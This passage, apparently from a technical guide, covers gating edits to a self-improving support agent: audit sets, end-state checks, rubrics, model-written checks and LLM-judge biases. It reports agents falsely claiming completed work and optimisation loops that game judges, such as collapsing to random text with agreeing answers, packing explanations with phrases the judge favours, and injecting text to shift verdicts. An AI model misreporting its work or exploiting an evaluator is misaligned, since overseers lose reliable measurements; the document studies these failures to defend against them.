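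An error of almost 6 points is still as large as many real gains. In loops with 256 selection items, the biased score on the selection set had a smaller typical error than the 64-item audit, 4.7 points against 6.7, so an audit set much smaller than the suite may add little. With 128 audit items the error was 4 to 5 points, and reliably measuring differences of a few points takes several hundred items. The shop has a large archive, so its main work is writing the criteria. It should also check the audit score on a fixed schedule and not use it to choose between versions, because the audit set becomes a second suite the first time it is used that way.

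A frozen suite becomes less useful as it is reused. Under REUSE's budget, a third promotion in round 10 requires 21 clean wins. Suppose the shop plans five suites over the year and gives each a fifth of the 5% allowance. A new suite then requires only ten clean wins in its first round, and its 150 tasks include failures that no earlier edit has been selected for fixing. On these numbers, it would be reasonable to replace the suite after about every second promotion, or sooner if the gain on the suite clearly differs from the gain on the audit set. The gate should still require real evidence on the new tasks, because the incumbent's lucky results on the old suite no longer make it harder for harmful edits to win.

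New tasks should come from recent requests by customers who appear in none of the existing sets. Like a corrected suite, the new suite counts as a new version, but the original agent should run on it as well as the incumbent before any candidate does. Without those runs, a drop from 82% to 74% could mean that the new tasks are harder or that the old score was inflated by 8 points. The retired tasks can join the development set, where the proposer may read them.

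Eventually, the audit will show that an accepted change was a mistake, and the team will want to undo it. *EvoUndo* (2026) points out that tests can show that a change improves the agent without showing that the change's lasting effects can be removed. The steps for removing them may be unknown, may depend on what the agent has stored since, or may be impossible to express in the available recovery commands.

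Suppose an edit makes the shop's agent merge its notes on each customer into one summary. Restoring last month's rule file would leave the old agent with summaries it can't use, and restoring last month's notes as well would delete everything customers have said since. A working undo would keep the original notes beside the summaries and convert newer summaries back into notes. In *EvoUndo*, a model writes both the edits and the programs that reverse them, and the evaluation runs each reversal on many possible states of the harness.

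The shop can do something similar before it promotes an edit that touches memory or tools. It can apply and reverse the edit on three copies of the system: one taken that day, one where the agent has since handled a week of conversations, and one that includes a later promotion. If any reversal fails to restore the agent's earlier behaviour and keep the new customer records, the edit isn't ready, whatever its score. Reversing an edit can't recover a refund that has already gone out, so edits to the refund rules should start with a small share of customers.

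## What to measure when the task has no numeric score

The gate's calculations use only $W$ and $L$, the numbers of tasks the candidate wins and loses, so the shop doesn't need a numeric score. For each task, it needs a verdict on whether the candidate's output is better, worse or the same. For example, a reply to a complaint about a rude courier has no correct score, but someone who reads two replies can often say which is better. A paired test treats these verdicts the same way it treats passes and failures.

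A verdict of "same" gives the gate no evidence. Suppose a candidate handles ten tasks better than the incumbent and two worse. With a measure that detects every difference, the candidate passes the sign test ($p = 0.02$). A measure that detects only half of them would give about five wins and one loss ($p = 0.11$), and the gate would reject a good edit. Wrong verdicts are more dangerous, because they can turn losses into wins. The options below are therefore ordered roughly from measures that give the same verdict every time to those that need a reader to judge the output.

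| What to compare | Detects | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state of the database or files | Actions that are wrong, missing or only claimed | What the agent told the customer | Writing the expected state |
| Requirements checked by code | Wrong amounts, skipped steps | Correct content in unexpected words | Writing and testing each rule |
| Relations between outputs | Decisions that change with irrelevant wording | Mistakes the agent makes every time | At least twice as many runs |
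| A previously accepted output | Unintended changes | Whether a change is an improvement | Reading the differences |
| Signals from users | Problems nobody anticipated | Customers who give up, decisions that are too generous | Weeks of live traffic |
| Expert choice between two outputs | Quality that is hard to define | Facts that the text doesn't show | Minutes of expert time per pair |
| Rubric of yes-or-no items | Which aspect improved or got worse | Qualities not on the list | A reader for the vague items |

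### Checking what the agent did

The end state is the first thing to measure because an agent's own account of its work is unreliable. *τ-Voice* (2026) describes a support agent that changed the address in a customer's profile and falsely claimed to have changed it on the customer's orders too. The database showed that the agent had made only one of the four required changes. A model that grades the whole conversation can miss this kind of error. In an example from *SAGE* (2026), an agent replies fluently but writes an unsupported value to the customer's record. Such a judge accepts the reply, while a check of the record catches the error.

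End-state checks can cover most business tasks. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with an expected one in all 507 of its cases, and only 30 also need a yes-or-no question about the agent's final reply. Its designers chose the cases, so end-state checks probably cover a smaller share of the tasks in a real archive.

The comparison can be strict or selective. *EVA-Bench* (2026) hashes the entire final database and passes the agent only if the result matches the expected hash. This catches a duplicate refund, but it would also fail an agent that worded an internal note differently. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) lists only the values that must be present and separately checks that the agent left unrelated records alone. This suits the shop better. For the cracked vase, the refund criterion would also require that no other order change.

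Checks for requests that the agent should refuse need extra care. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official checks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, on attempts known to be right or wrong. On 24 of 146 airline and banking tasks, the correct solution doesn't change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On another 33 tasks, an agent that did nothing failed the checks, but at least one near miss passed, such as an attempt with one step left out. Before freezing a check, the shop should run it on an empty attempt and a near miss as well as on the reference solution.

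Code can also check parts of the conversation, such as whether the amount in the reply matches the amount in the record, but it is less reliable at checking meaning. A rule that requires the word "refund" will fail a reply such as "we've put the money back on your card".

### When nobody has written the right answer

Even without an expected answer, the shop may know how two answers should be related. The decision should stay the same if a customer describes the broken vase in different words, and it should change if a return request moves from inside the return period to outside it. The shop needs to test both kinds of relation, because an agent that refuses every request would pass the first kind. The agent's decisions also vary between runs of the same wording, so only disagreement above that level suggests that the wording matters.

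Code can also compare the agent's reply with one that someone has already approved, checking the decision, the amount and any promised date while ignoring the phrasing. A difference may not be an error, so a person should read both replies before the gate records a loss. Otherwise the suite would preserve the old agent's habits and penalise every improvement on them.

Customers provide signals when they correct the agent, write again or reopen a ticket. A model plays the customer in a frozen suite, so the shop collects these signals during the gradual rollout instead. They accumulate slowly. If customers normally reopen 8% of conversations and an edit raises this to 10%, the shop needs about 3,200 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 40,000 requests a year, that is roughly two months of traffic. These signals also make an overly generous agent look better,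 since a customer who receives a refund that the policy forbids has no reason to complain.

Support staff can compare two replies directly, in random order and without knowing which version wrote which. At three minutes a pair, 150 pairs take seven and a half hours per candidate, so 50 candidates would take 375 hours. Most pairs don't need reading, because the faster checks have already settled them or because a narrow edit left the reply essentially unchanged. If 30 pairs remain, one candidate takes an hour and a half. The staff can't tell from the text whether a refund went through, so their preference should not override the database record.

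### Splitting "a good support reply" into six items

An expert's preference doesn't identify which part of a reply got better or worse. A rubric does this by replacing one broad question with several narrow ones. For the shop, it might contain these items:

| Item | What settles it |
|---|---|
| 1. The refund or replacement that the policy requires exists, and no unrelated record changed | Code, on the database |
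| 2. Every amount, date and order number in the reply matches the records | Code, on the reply and the database |
| 3. The agent confirmed the customer's identity before changing anything | Code, on the trace |
| 4. The reply honours what the shop promised this customer earlier | The archive |
| 5. The reply answers every question the customer asked | Judgement |
| 6. The tone suits the situation | Judgement |

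Item 4 needs the archive because the promise, perhaps a £10 voucher that a colleague offered last week, may not appear in the current conversation. Someone has to find it only once, when the task enters the suite, and code can then look for the voucher. The shop can narrow item 5 similarly. If the vase customer asks when the money will arrive and whether to throw the vase away, the item becomes two specific questions. Item 6 still needs a reader. Six items on 150 tasks require 900 verdicts per version, but if code settles the first four items, 300 verdicts remain for a person or a model.

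The usual way to combine the items is a weighted sum,

$$E = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the statement in item $i$ is true of the reply and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the number of points for that item, which is negative for faults. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, object that this treats the items as independent, when some are prerequisites for others or should override them. With one point per item, a reply that promises a refund the agent never made scores 5/6, the same as a correct reply that is a little curt. The shop should therefore treat the first three items as vetoes. If the candidate fails one that the incumbent passes, it loses the task, however good its tone is. The gate compares the remaining items only when the two versions are equal on these three.

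### Letting a model write the check once

Writing checks for 150 tasks is slow, but a language model can do much of it. The model turns the requirements into a program that judges every output without calling a model again. Dhole and colleagues had three models translate general rubrics into Python and tested whether the programs chose the better of two answers. The best programs were right 91% of the time on arguments and 75% on general assistant replies, compared with 90% and 79% for GPT-5.5 choosing directly. On medical answers, the best program was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 reached 64%. The programs' scores are inflated because each is the best of nine sets, chosen using the same data that produced the scores. The worst sets were right 67% of the time on arguments and 58% on assistant replies.

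*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) presents ExecJudges, a method that grades documents with a separate set of programs for each search topic. A model receives the query, the official grading guidelines and a few graded examples from other topics. It then writes a program that answers yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it is on the subject and whether it contains an exact answer. A fixed formula, which the model can't change, converts the answers into a grade. The model writes three programs independently, and ExecJudges averages their grades and rounds down.

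The researchers compared the grades with those of trained assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the three collections used to develop and pilot the method, ExecJudges scored 0.48 to 0.65, about level with a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge that graded the documents itself (0.50 to 0.64). On the four test collections, it was level on one and lower on three, scoring 0.39 to 0.55 against the judge's 0.48 to 0.68. When the model was also given 16 documents on the topic that NIST had already graded, its programs scored 0.42 to 0.76 across all seven collections.

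Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, which would be $26 to $74 for 150 tasks. The programs became cheaper than the Sonnet judge only above about 200 to 350 documents per topic. A gate that runs 50 candidates once each produces 50 new outputs per task, so the programs are unlikely to save the shop money.

It also needs a separate check for each task. When Agichtein and colleagues used one program for all topics, agreement fell to between −0.09 and 0.12 on the development and pilot collections. Topic-specific programs relied too heavily on particular words. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage used none of these phrases but explained how heat and cold travel across the uninsulated parts of a wall. NIST gave it 2 out of 3. ExecJudges gave it 0, because averaging three programs couldn't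 correct an assumption that all three shared.

Veritas writes checks for agents' actions, which is closer to what the shop needs. A coding agent receives the task description and the starting state, without a correct solution or an attempt to judge, and writes a program that will judge later attempts. Veritas gives an ordinary coding agent a list of the evidence the program will have, a library of 19,603 rules that tasks tend to leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. For example, the description of a refund task may omit the rules that the agent handling the refund must ask for confirmation first and report the result afterwards.

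When a requirement leaves a record in the database, Veritas uses that record to judge whether the requirement was met. In one banking test, the researchers took a correct run and deleted the step that logged the identity verification. The check written by an ordinary coding agent still passed the run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation, but the Veritas check marked the run as failed.

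On 58 τ²-bench tasks, Veritas agreed with the official verdicts at a Cohen's κ of 0.79 (κ has the same endpoints as α). The best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same model reached 0.73. This lead is weak evidence, because two runs of one of those agents differed by 0.08 and the team had developed Veritas on these tasks. The gain over OpenCode, the agent Veritas is built on, is more convincing (0.79 against 0.56).

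Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve Veritas with a gated loop. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed one edit to the harness that writes the checks. A script rejected edits that named particular tasks or benchmarks, and the loop kept an edit only if agreement with the official verdicts rose on validation tasks. Of the four edits it kept, two changed how the system delivered its checks on benchmarks that are not among the main results. The other two added the principles that checks should use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong and should make sure the finished program loads.

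The loop accepted both principles in its first four rounds, when the rule required neither a significance test nor a second run. In the last seven rounds, the rule required both, and the loop accepted nothing. The two principles may still be useful, since removing all nine principles lowered agreement on τ²-bench from 0.79 to 0.25, but nobody tested these two separately.

### Why fixed code is easier to freeze, and how it goes wrong

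A program gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same output. The shop can store the program with the suite, include it in the suite's hash and ask the policy owner to read it. A model's verdicts are harder to keep constant because it judges afresh each time. Zhang and colleagues audited MCP-Atlas, a benchmark on which one model judges all 500 tasks. They gave the judge identical input twice at temperature zero, and it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. At that rate, judging the shop's 150 outputs a second time would change about 22 verdicts, more than the 16 discordant tasks in the earlier comparison of incumbent and candidate. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks.

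But a program can also repeat the same mistake every time it runs. In one τ²-bench task, a customer books a flight and asks to use her full free baggage allowance. The policy gives her one free bag, but the agent writing the check couldn't see the policy. It looked through existing bookings, found that nobody with her type of ticket had any bags, and wrote a check that required zero. The check rejected the correct booking. In a self-modifying loop, it would give a higher score to an edit that stopped the booking agent from offering free bags.

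With Veritas's additions, the same coding agent found a rule about a different ticket type and inferred the correct allowance, partly by guessing. The mistake was easy to see because the requirement was a single line comparing the number of bags with zero. Someone who knew the policy could have corrected it in a minute. This is a strong reason to have the policy owner approve each requirement, even when a model writes the code.

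More often, the checks are too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If the shop's checks were equally strict, a perfect agent would pass about 68 of the 150 tasks. Both versions of the agent would fail most of the other tasks, and the gate would record those tasks as "same" even if the edit had fixed or broken something. Running the shop's own reference solutions through the checks before freezing the suite would expose most of these faults. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their generated checks as the gate in a self-improvement loop, so the effect of the remaining errors is unknown.

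Readable code is also easier to game, as Dhole and colleagues warn, so the program should be hidden from the proposer as carefully as the suite tasks are.

### Learning from execution feedback

The proposer needs a signal as well as the gate, because it can't write a useful lesson without information about which attempts went wrong. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang and colleagues withheld the correct answers and let the agent build its playbook from execution feedback, such as whether its code ran or returned an error. The average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4% to 57.2%, close to the 59.4% reached with the correct answers.

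The results were worse on FiNER, where the model has to label numbers in financial documents with one of 139 types. A wrong label causes no error, so the agent gets no sign that it made a mistake. A playbook built on training data raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when the agent had the correct answers, but only to 71.1% when it didn't. When the agent updated its playbook while working through the test questions without correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. The researchers attribute such declines to misleading lessons that enter the playbook when feedback is unreliable. Three other models, however, gained 1.1 to 3.9 points under the same conditions.

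Later experiments suggest that an agent can draw bad lessons even from accurate feedback. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), a smaller model built playbooks for AppWorld knowing only whether it had passed or failed each task. Every playbook lowered its performance, one by 69.6 points. With feedback on which tests had failed, three runs of the same method scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, against 78.4 with no playbook. The agent's own ratings of its lessons were a poor indicator of which ones did harm. Keeping only the entries it had marked as most helpful failed to remove the harm in three of the four settings where the playbook had lowered performance.

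How an agent stores its lessons can matter more than the quality of its feedback. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a playbook agent that graded its own work scored 81.2%, compared with 76.4% for the plain agent. When it was given the correct verdict on every task, it scored 80.4%, no better than when it graded itself. According to the paper, the agent lost the lessons from either kind of feedback because it rewrote its whole playbook after each task.

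In the shop, an error from the refund tool is good evidence that a refund failed, but a successful call doesn't show that the policy allowed the refund. The proposer can still learn from such signals, because the frozen suite will test any rule it writes. A reply about a rude courier produces no execution feedback, so the shop can include it in the suite only if a person or a model compares the two versions' replies.

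## How an LLM judge errs when it compares two versions

An LLM judge can read 30 pairs of replies in minutes, which makes it an attractive substitute for staff when code can't check the replies. But if its mistakes systematically favour one version, they can decide the comparison.

LLM judging spread after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five newer judges on 400 pairs from the same benchmark, and the best setup matched people's choices on 71% of them. Soumik counts a judge's tie as a match only if people also called it a tie, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

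### Three ways to ask for a verdict

A judge can grade one reply at a time, with a pass or fail or a score on a scale. The gate then compares the grades for the two versions' replies. This misses small differences, since two acceptable replies both pass even if one is clearer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges also tend to favour score options at particular positions in the rubric's list. Using a few random orders of the options reduced this bias for most models. When one prompt covers several criteria, the order of the criteria shifts the scores too.

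A judge can also read both replies and choose the better one, which makes small differences easier to detect. It should be allowed to answer "tie". *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices can't show how often two outputs are effectively equal. Suppose the candidate is better on nine of the shop's 30 pairs, worse on one and equal on 20. With ties allowed, nine wins and one loss pass the sign test ($p = 0.01$). If the judge has to pick a winner and splits the equal pairs ten to ten, the candidate gets 19 wins and 11 losses ($p = 0.10$), and the gate rejects a good edit.

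Finally, the judge can compare a reply with a reference answer known to be correct. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. The judge passed 85% of the answers that the raters considered correct (its *true-pass rate*) and 3% of those they considered wrong (its *false-pass rate*). It mostly erred by rejecting answers that the raters considered correct, such as some that were accurate but not specific enough.

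### Which reply comes first

When a judge chooses between two replies, its verdict can depend on their order. Zhang and Meng's team treats this as a fixed bonus for one position. Let $\theta$ be reply A's advantage in quality and $\beta$ the bonus for coming first. The log-odds that the judge prefers A to B are then

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \ \text{ with A first}, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta \ \text{ with B first}.$$

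With only one order, nobody can tell quality from position. With both, the bonus cancels, because $\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA} = 4\theta$.

The team gave three judges pairs of text summaries in both orders, at temperature zero. The table covers the pairs on which the verdict changed with the order.

| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | Chose the second both times | Chose the first both times | Other changes |
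|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimated $\beta$ was −2.35. Under the statistical model, if two summaries are equally good and the judge doesn't call a tie, the odds that it picks the second are $e^{4.7}$, or about 110 to one. A shop that always showed this judge the candidate's reply second could promote almost any harmless edit.

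Soumik's study found almost no position bias in five judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B), at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the reply in the same position. But the two replies in that test were identical, which makes "tie" the obvious answer. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two replies differ only slightly in quality, and a narrow edit to an agent produces such pairs. *DIAL* (2026) adds that the effect differs between judges and tasks, so the shop has to test its own judge on its own replies.

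The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and record a tie unless the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judge calls, and it can't show which version is better when the verdict changes with the order. With a judge as biased as Claude Haiku 4.5, it would record many real improvements as ties.

### Length, layout and polish

Judges tend to overrate features that are visible in the text and underrate faults that take reasoning to find. Soumik measured this with 50 pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Another 50 pairs set an answer against an expanded version almost three times as long. The right verdict for every pair was a tie. Each score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the formatted or longer version, minus the share on which it preferred the other.

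| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Some preference for formatting may be legitimate, because it can make an answer easier to read. But on 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The judges handled length better when the shorter answer had been cut off, with all five choosing the complete one in at least 88% of cases.

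A judge can miss serious faults in polished work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a field trial in which a judge rated software on a five-point scale. The judge gave one service a 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, but an expert gave it a 1 because it leaked memory until it crashed. Another package silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive. The equivalent in the shop is a warm, well-organised reply about a refund that the customer should not have received.

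Stripping the formatting before judging removes one cue that can mislead the judge, but it also hides real improvements, such as return instructions set out in numbered steps. Correcting for length can likewise hide an improvement when the longer reply is more complete. Telling the judge what to look for seems to be of limited help. After Wahi tightened a rubric over four rounds, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 23 of 54 software directories, down from 25. The number then rose to 28 when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. These are small changes from single runs, and a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so they are weak evidence for any particular prompt. Soumik's larger study combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini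 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Text from the judge's own family

Many judges overrate text written by themselves or by related models. One explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that a judge favours text to which it would assign a high probability. If so, the judge doesn't need to recognise the author, and the bias can extend to any text in a similar style.

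*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether precise criteria stop judges from favoring their own output. Twelve models judged whether programs would pass particular unit tests, which the researchers could verify by running the code. Among the tests that a program failed, GPT-5 wrongly marked its own programs as passing 20 times as often as programs from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear bias. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its high ratio comes from a small number of mistakes. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges.

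Only some LLM judges favor their own outputs. In *UDA* (2025), self-ratings on one benchmark ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on instructions that code could check, and found much more self-preference when judges chose between two outputs than when they graded each one alone.

A judge from another family is a sensible choice, and so is a panel drawn from several families. In Pombal and colleagues' test, a majority vote among five judges reduced the bias without removing it. Larger panels bring diminishing returns. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected the most reliable judges for each text from a pool of ten, and accuracy peaked at about five to eight judges. Their method needs human scores to learn which judges to trust. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

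### The same reply, judged twice

In the last section's MCP-Atlas audit, about 14% of the judge's verdicts changed when the input was repeated. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found similar instability across several tasks, even with the same prompts and settings. Qwen 3 was more consistent than the older Llama 3.1 but still often fell short of the usual reliability standards.

Asking the judge three times and taking the majority helps more when the instability is spread evenly across tasks than when it is concentrated in some of them. A 14% change rate could mean that every verdict has an 8% chance of departing from the judge's usual answer, in which case a majority of three would cut that chance to less than 2%. It could also mean that the judge is perfectly stable on 71% of tasks and chooses at random on the other 29%, where a majority of three would still be random. The real pattern is probably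 somewhere between these, with most changes on borderline replies. Repeated votes also don't correct a bias that is present every time.

### Answers the judge could not have worked out

A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether an answer is right, so it is likely to miss a mistake it would have made itself. Earlier work cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that such judges tend to give credit to wrong answers.

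Pombal and colleagues' programming test gives an idea of how much the judge's own ability matters. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right about 97% and 95% of the unit tests, while the small Gemma 3 4B was right about 46%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Size wasn't a reliable guide, since Qwen 3 235B managed 65% and its 30B relative 79%. (The researchers did not report whether each judge could have solved the problems it was judging, which would be a more direct test.)

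In the shop, a judge that can't tell whether a reply is correct usually lacks information. For example, a judge that doesn't know the shop's rule on gift orders will accept a polite reply that wrongly promises the refund to the recipient. Giving the judge the relevant policy and a reference answer largely fixes that case.

But a reference answer can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that judges given only a reference gave low scores to correct answers that it omitted, and that averaging several judges' scores did not help. The judge may also compare wording instead of meaning. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and medical experts graded answers against the same references and agreed at a Cohen's κ of 0.65. The experts focused on clinically relevant errors, while LLM judges relied more on surface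 overlap with the reference and often missed errors of context.

### When the judge model changes

The shop's suite is frozen, but the provider may replace the model that judges it, and a newer judge is not necessarily a better one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judge versions on student essays. Its pre-registered hypothesis was that a new version would differ in strictness but not in how well it ranked essays. All five version changes did shift the judge's strictness, but four also changed the agreement score. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the score rose by 0.025 to 0.059 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 from 4.5 to 4.6. An earlier audit, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) summarises, reached a similar conclusion for Qwen3 judges, where only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy.

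The judge's prompt needs the same care as its model version, because changing either could lower the scores and make the agent seem to have declined. To simulate judge drift, *Who Drifted* (2026) either substituted a smaller judge or told the same judge to be strict and choose the lower score when in doubt.

The shop should fix the judge's version and prompt, include both in the suite's hash, and judge the incumbent's replies again alongside the candidate's. But providers eventually retire old judge versions. To connect old and new scores, the shop can keep a set of old replies and have both the old and new judges grade them.

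This correction works for human raters, whose standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed 18 models that had not changed, and people voted "both are bad" significantly more often over time on comparisons involving 17 of them. Subtracting the trend in comparisons between other unchanged models reduced the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.19. The subtraction works because the raters became stricter about all the models together. If a new LLM judge is stricter only about long replies, the old replies must include enough long ones to correct the comparison.

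### Which errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison

Because the gate needs only the difference between the two versions, an error that affects both equally does less damage. Let $p$ be the incumbent's true success rate, $a$ the judge's true-pass rate and $b$ its false-pass rate. The judge passes a share $ap + b(1-p)$ of the incumbent's replies. If the candidate's true success rate is $p'$ and the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured difference is

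$$(a-b)(p'-p).$$

Suppose an edit lowers true success from 70% to 66%, and the judge passes 90% of successful replies and 20% of failed ones. It then passes 69.0% of the incumbent's replies and 66.2% of the candidate's. The measured drop is in the right direction, but it is 2.8 points instead of 4, or 0.7 times the true drop. If the noise is about the same, the gate needs roughly twice as many tasks to detect the drop as it would with an error-free judge.

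Now suppose the edit also makes wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge's false-pass rate on the candidate rises to 0.3. It passes $0.9 \times 0.66 + 0.3 \times 0.34 = 69.6\%$ of the candidate's replies. The same 4-point loss now looks like a gain of 0.6 points. With $a'$ and $b'$ for the judge's error rates on the candidate, the measured difference is

$$(a-b)(p'-p) + p'(a'-a) + (1-p')(b'-b).$$

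The last two terms come entirely from the judge, and here they add 3.4 points. A rise of 8 points in the false-pass rate would already be enough to hide the loss. The candidate gets 51 of the shop's 150 tasks wrong, so that rise amounts to only four or five wrong replies that the judge used to fail and now passes.

Whether a particular bias cancels therefore depends on what the edit changes.

| Judge error | Mostly cancels if | Favours one version if |
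|---|---|---|
| Order | The judge sees both orders | The candidate always has the same place |
| Length and style | Both versions write alike | The edit changes length, layout or tone |
| Own family's text | Both versions run on the same model | Model-written text replaces text written by staff |
| Random inconsistency | The gate averages over many tasks | It doesn't, but it adds false wins and losses |
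| Missing knowledge | Both versions' mistakes are equally convincing | The edit makes mistakes sound more certain |
| New judge version | The same judge grades both versions | The gate reuses the incumbent's old verdicts |

The same judge can err at different rates on the two versions. While Tayebati and colleagues were developing their self-healing harness on AppWorld, their judges treated harmless calls to its read-only tools as mistakes. The judges blamed such calls in 14% of a sample of their written rationales, and they gave 31 unjustified scores of zero. After the team told the judges to treat these tools neutrally, the figures fell to 0.17% and one across 4,800 sampled rationales.

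Tayebati and colleagues point out that both versions in each reported comparison faced the same judge prompts. But the unmodified agent doesn't have these tools, so the fault could lower only the harness version's scores. The fault didn't affect their reported results, which came from the benchmarks' own graders. A gate that relied on the faulty judge could have rejected a useful rule because following it required more of these calls. The shop can look for similar faults by reading a sample of the judge's rationales for each version separately.

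### Why a loop finds the judge's mistakes

An edit can mislead the judge even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the support agent adds a rule to end every conversation by confirming that the problem has been solved and listing the steps taken. The customer gets a clear summary when the agent has solved the problem, but when it hasn't, the reply falsely says it has, and the judge may count the problem as solved. The proposer meant to improve communication, and the gate kept the edit because its score rose.

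Selection makes such cases more common among accepted edits than among proposed ones. Each measured change combines a real effect with an effect from changes in the judge's errors, and the gate sees only their sum. Suppose the two are independent, centred on zero and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_t$ for the real effect and $\sigma_j$ for the judge's. On average, the real share of a measured gain is

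$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_j^2}.$$

If edits typically change real performance by 1 point and the judge's errors by 2, only a fifth of the apparent gain is real, so an edit that appears to gain 5 points really gains 1. A larger suite reduces the inflation that comes from reusing a small one, but it doesn't reduce this error, because the judge would make the same mistakes on the new tasks. An audit set scored by the same judge would also have this error.

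Accepting an edit of this kind makes the next regression harder to detect. In the worked example, once the shop promotes the more convincing agent, the judge's false-pass rate on the incumbent is 0.3. The factor $a-b$ falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so later losses look even smaller.

People can also attack a judge deliberately, by putting text in an output that shifts its verdict.

### Experiments on optimising against a model's verdict

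In 2023, Gao and colleagues studied training against a reward model, a model that learns to predict people's ratings. According to *Qualixar OS* (2026), they found that continued training raised the predicted rating while true performance eventually fell.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the judge with the model's agreement with itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each maths problem 32 times, and training rewarded every attempt that gave the most common answer. This signal is reasonable at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on separate competition problems about matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the third, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed.

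The reward jumped at the same moment. The model had learnt to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, so its attempts agreed perfectly. Longer training on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained on a majority vote. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward. The rising reward alone would have looked like progress. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping the training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to choose when.

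These experiments changed the models' weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that changing weights, choosing among outputs and rewriting prompts can all exploit an evaluator's mistakes, though the behaviours each method can produce may differ. A rewritten prompt is unlikely to make an agent produce random text, but it can easily change how the agent explains itself.

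In Wahi's field trial, a loop rewrote the prompt of an agent that checks contracts, and an LLM judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave too much weight to certain standard phrases. The loop found a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a block of those phrases. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding faulty clauses did not change.

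A wrong reference can do more damage, because the loop may remove a part of the agent that works. In one case, a data-processing error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked the required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted the report as a false alarm, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

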